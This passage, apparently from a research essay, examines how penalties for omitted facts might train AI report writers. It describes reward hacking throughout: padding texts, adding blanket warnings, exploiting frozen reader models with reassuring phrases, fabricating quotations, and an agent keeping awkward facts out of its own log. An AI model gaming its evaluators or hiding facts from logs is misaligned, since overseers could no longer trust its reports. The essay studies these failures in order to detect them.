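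In a follow-up, the researchers subtracted from the reward 0.25 times the share of the 12 findings that the checklist omitted. A checklist with 7.6 findings would lose about 0.09, which is small compared with the reward of 1 for a correct verdict. The penalty was still enough to make all three new runs list all 12 findings on every validation checklist, but the researchers detected no improvement in how well the checklists distinguished the X-rays.

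Filling in 12 boxes is also much easier than fitting ten thousand lines of logs into a short message. When the writer can't include everything, a fixed penalty per omission doesn't help it choose what to keep. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) gives an idea of what such a penalty would do to summaries. The study trained a text-similarity model to place a text closer to a rewording that kept all its facts than to a near-copy with one fact changed. After training, the model still placed the near-copy closer in about 71% of cases, down from nearly all of them. As a side effect, it began to treat missing facts as differences.

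On 1,600 news summaries, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and experts' ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.02 for factual consistency and from 0.41 to 0.12 for relevance. A good summary leaves out most of its source, and the new model apparently gave lower scores for that. Training also pushed most pairs of texts into a narrow range of high scores, which may explain part of the drop. If a reporter were trained on these scores, every missing fact would count against it, as would happen with a critic that may propose any decision at all.

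### Who learned, and from what

| Experiment | Model that learned | Did the critic or questioner learn? | Did the reward use known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None | No | No reward |
| Jeong and colleagues | Summarizer | No | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Solver and critic | Yes | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | None | No | No reward |
| Jin and colleagues | Answering model | No | Yes |
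| Han and colleagues | Proposer | Yes | Yes |
| Vosoughi and colleagues | Checklist writer | No | Yes, labels taken from reports |

For an omission penalty, the known answer would be the best action for a given reader in a given state. A program can compute this for a truck and a bridge, but nobody can for most reports. Among these experiments, only debate trained a model without known answers, and it did so in mathematics, a favorable setting because each problem has a single correct answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect on subjective questions. They also cite concurrent work on easier mathematics problems, in which accuracy improved but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

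### How the training could fail

The easiest way for a reporter to omit less is to write more. People in Wang and colleagues' study preferred SummQ's summaries to those of GPT-4o in 88% of comparisons and to those of o3 in 82%. After the researchers shortened SummQ's summaries, these figures fell to 65% and 60%, so length accounted for much of the original advantage. A strict length limit prevents such padding, and Jeong and colleagues trained successfully under one, although not against an adversary.

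A length limit doesn't prevent blanket warnings, because the reporter could add the five words "heavy vehicles may face restrictions" to every message. Suppose this raises the truck driver's estimate of the chance of a weight limit above one in seven, so he always takes the detour. In the 10% of cases with a weight limit, he avoids a 60-minute loss. In the other 90%, he wastes 10 minutes. His average loss across all cases is 9 minutes, compared with 6 if the reporter never mentioned restrictions.

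The omission penalty can therefore apply to the warning if the critic may also cite reassuring facts, such as map data showing that the bridge has no limit. A frozen reader model would keep reacting to a warning that appears in every message, though real drivers would soon ignore it. The developer could periodically update the reader model to reflect how often each kind of warning turns out to be right. Nobody has tested either remedy. The closest evidence that a reporter would put a warning in every message comes from the X-ray study, where the writer marked an enlarged heart on every image in two of the three original runs.

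A critic whose reward is the reader's regret has an incentive to invent unlikely readers with a great deal to lose. None of these experiments let a critic choose the decision problem, so it is unknown how extreme its choices would be. Bob's quibbles about real and complex numbers are at most a mild example. One remedy would be to draw 20 requests at random from the service's logs in each round and make the critic choose among them. If one request in ten comes from a heavy truck, the draw will include at least one such request 88% of the time. If only one in a thousand does, the figure is 2%. The critic could still raise rare cases, but only when they were drawn. Neither this remedy nor making the critic name a decision before it sees the full state has been tested.

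Both trained models can also exploit the frozen ones. The reporter might discover that the reader model ignores the critic's fact whenever the message ends with "I have checked all restrictions". The reader's decision then doesn't flip, so the reporter receives no penalty. Alice's impersonation of the judge shows how quickly a model can find such tricks. Bob also found one. Before the researchers limited the length of his critiques, he wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this in the mathematics experiments but left him less room to explain subtle errors.

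How the reader model interprets omissions is a particular weak point. Vosoughi and colleagues gave eight checkers true negative statements, such as "no pleural effusion", about findings that the checklist didn't mention. Individual checkers accepted between 1% and 97% of these statements. This affected the measured benefit of training. When the researchers entered unmentioned findings as absent and listed the findings in a fixed order, as they had during training, the gain on the validation pairs rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points for the training checker but fell from 7.0 to 3.1 for the medical model. Telling both checkers to count unlisted findings as absent didn't remove the disagreement.

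A developer can detect the problem by testing the reporter with reader models not used in training, as Vosoughi and colleagues did. Training with several different reader models might prevent it, but that is untested for omissions.

If the critic is weaker than the reporter, the penalty may fall because the reporter has learned which facts the critic misses. Jin and colleagues' results show that a weaker critic can still be useful, but they used known answers to discard its bad critiques. Training the critic alongside the reporter worked in the debate experiments. The developer could also delete an important fact from some messages and track how often the critic notices. If the reporter's penalty falls while the critic still catches most of the deleted facts, the reports have probably improved. If the critic's catch rate falls too, the critic has probably become worse. This check would be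 less informative about omissions that the developer would never think to plant, and nobody has tried it during this kind of training.

Some facts can't be checked by anyone involved. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, Bob began to fabricate quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. The string matching in Li and colleagues' training game deals with that problem, but it also leaves the critic unable to do anything about a missing fact that isn't in the record, for example because it is stored only in the reporter's weights.

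An agent that writes part of its own log could learn to keep awkward facts out of it, since it is penalized only for omitting facts the critic can cite. This would be harder if the surrounding software recorded the agent's commands and their results. That record would still miss facts the agent worked out but never wrote down, and there is no tested remedy for those.
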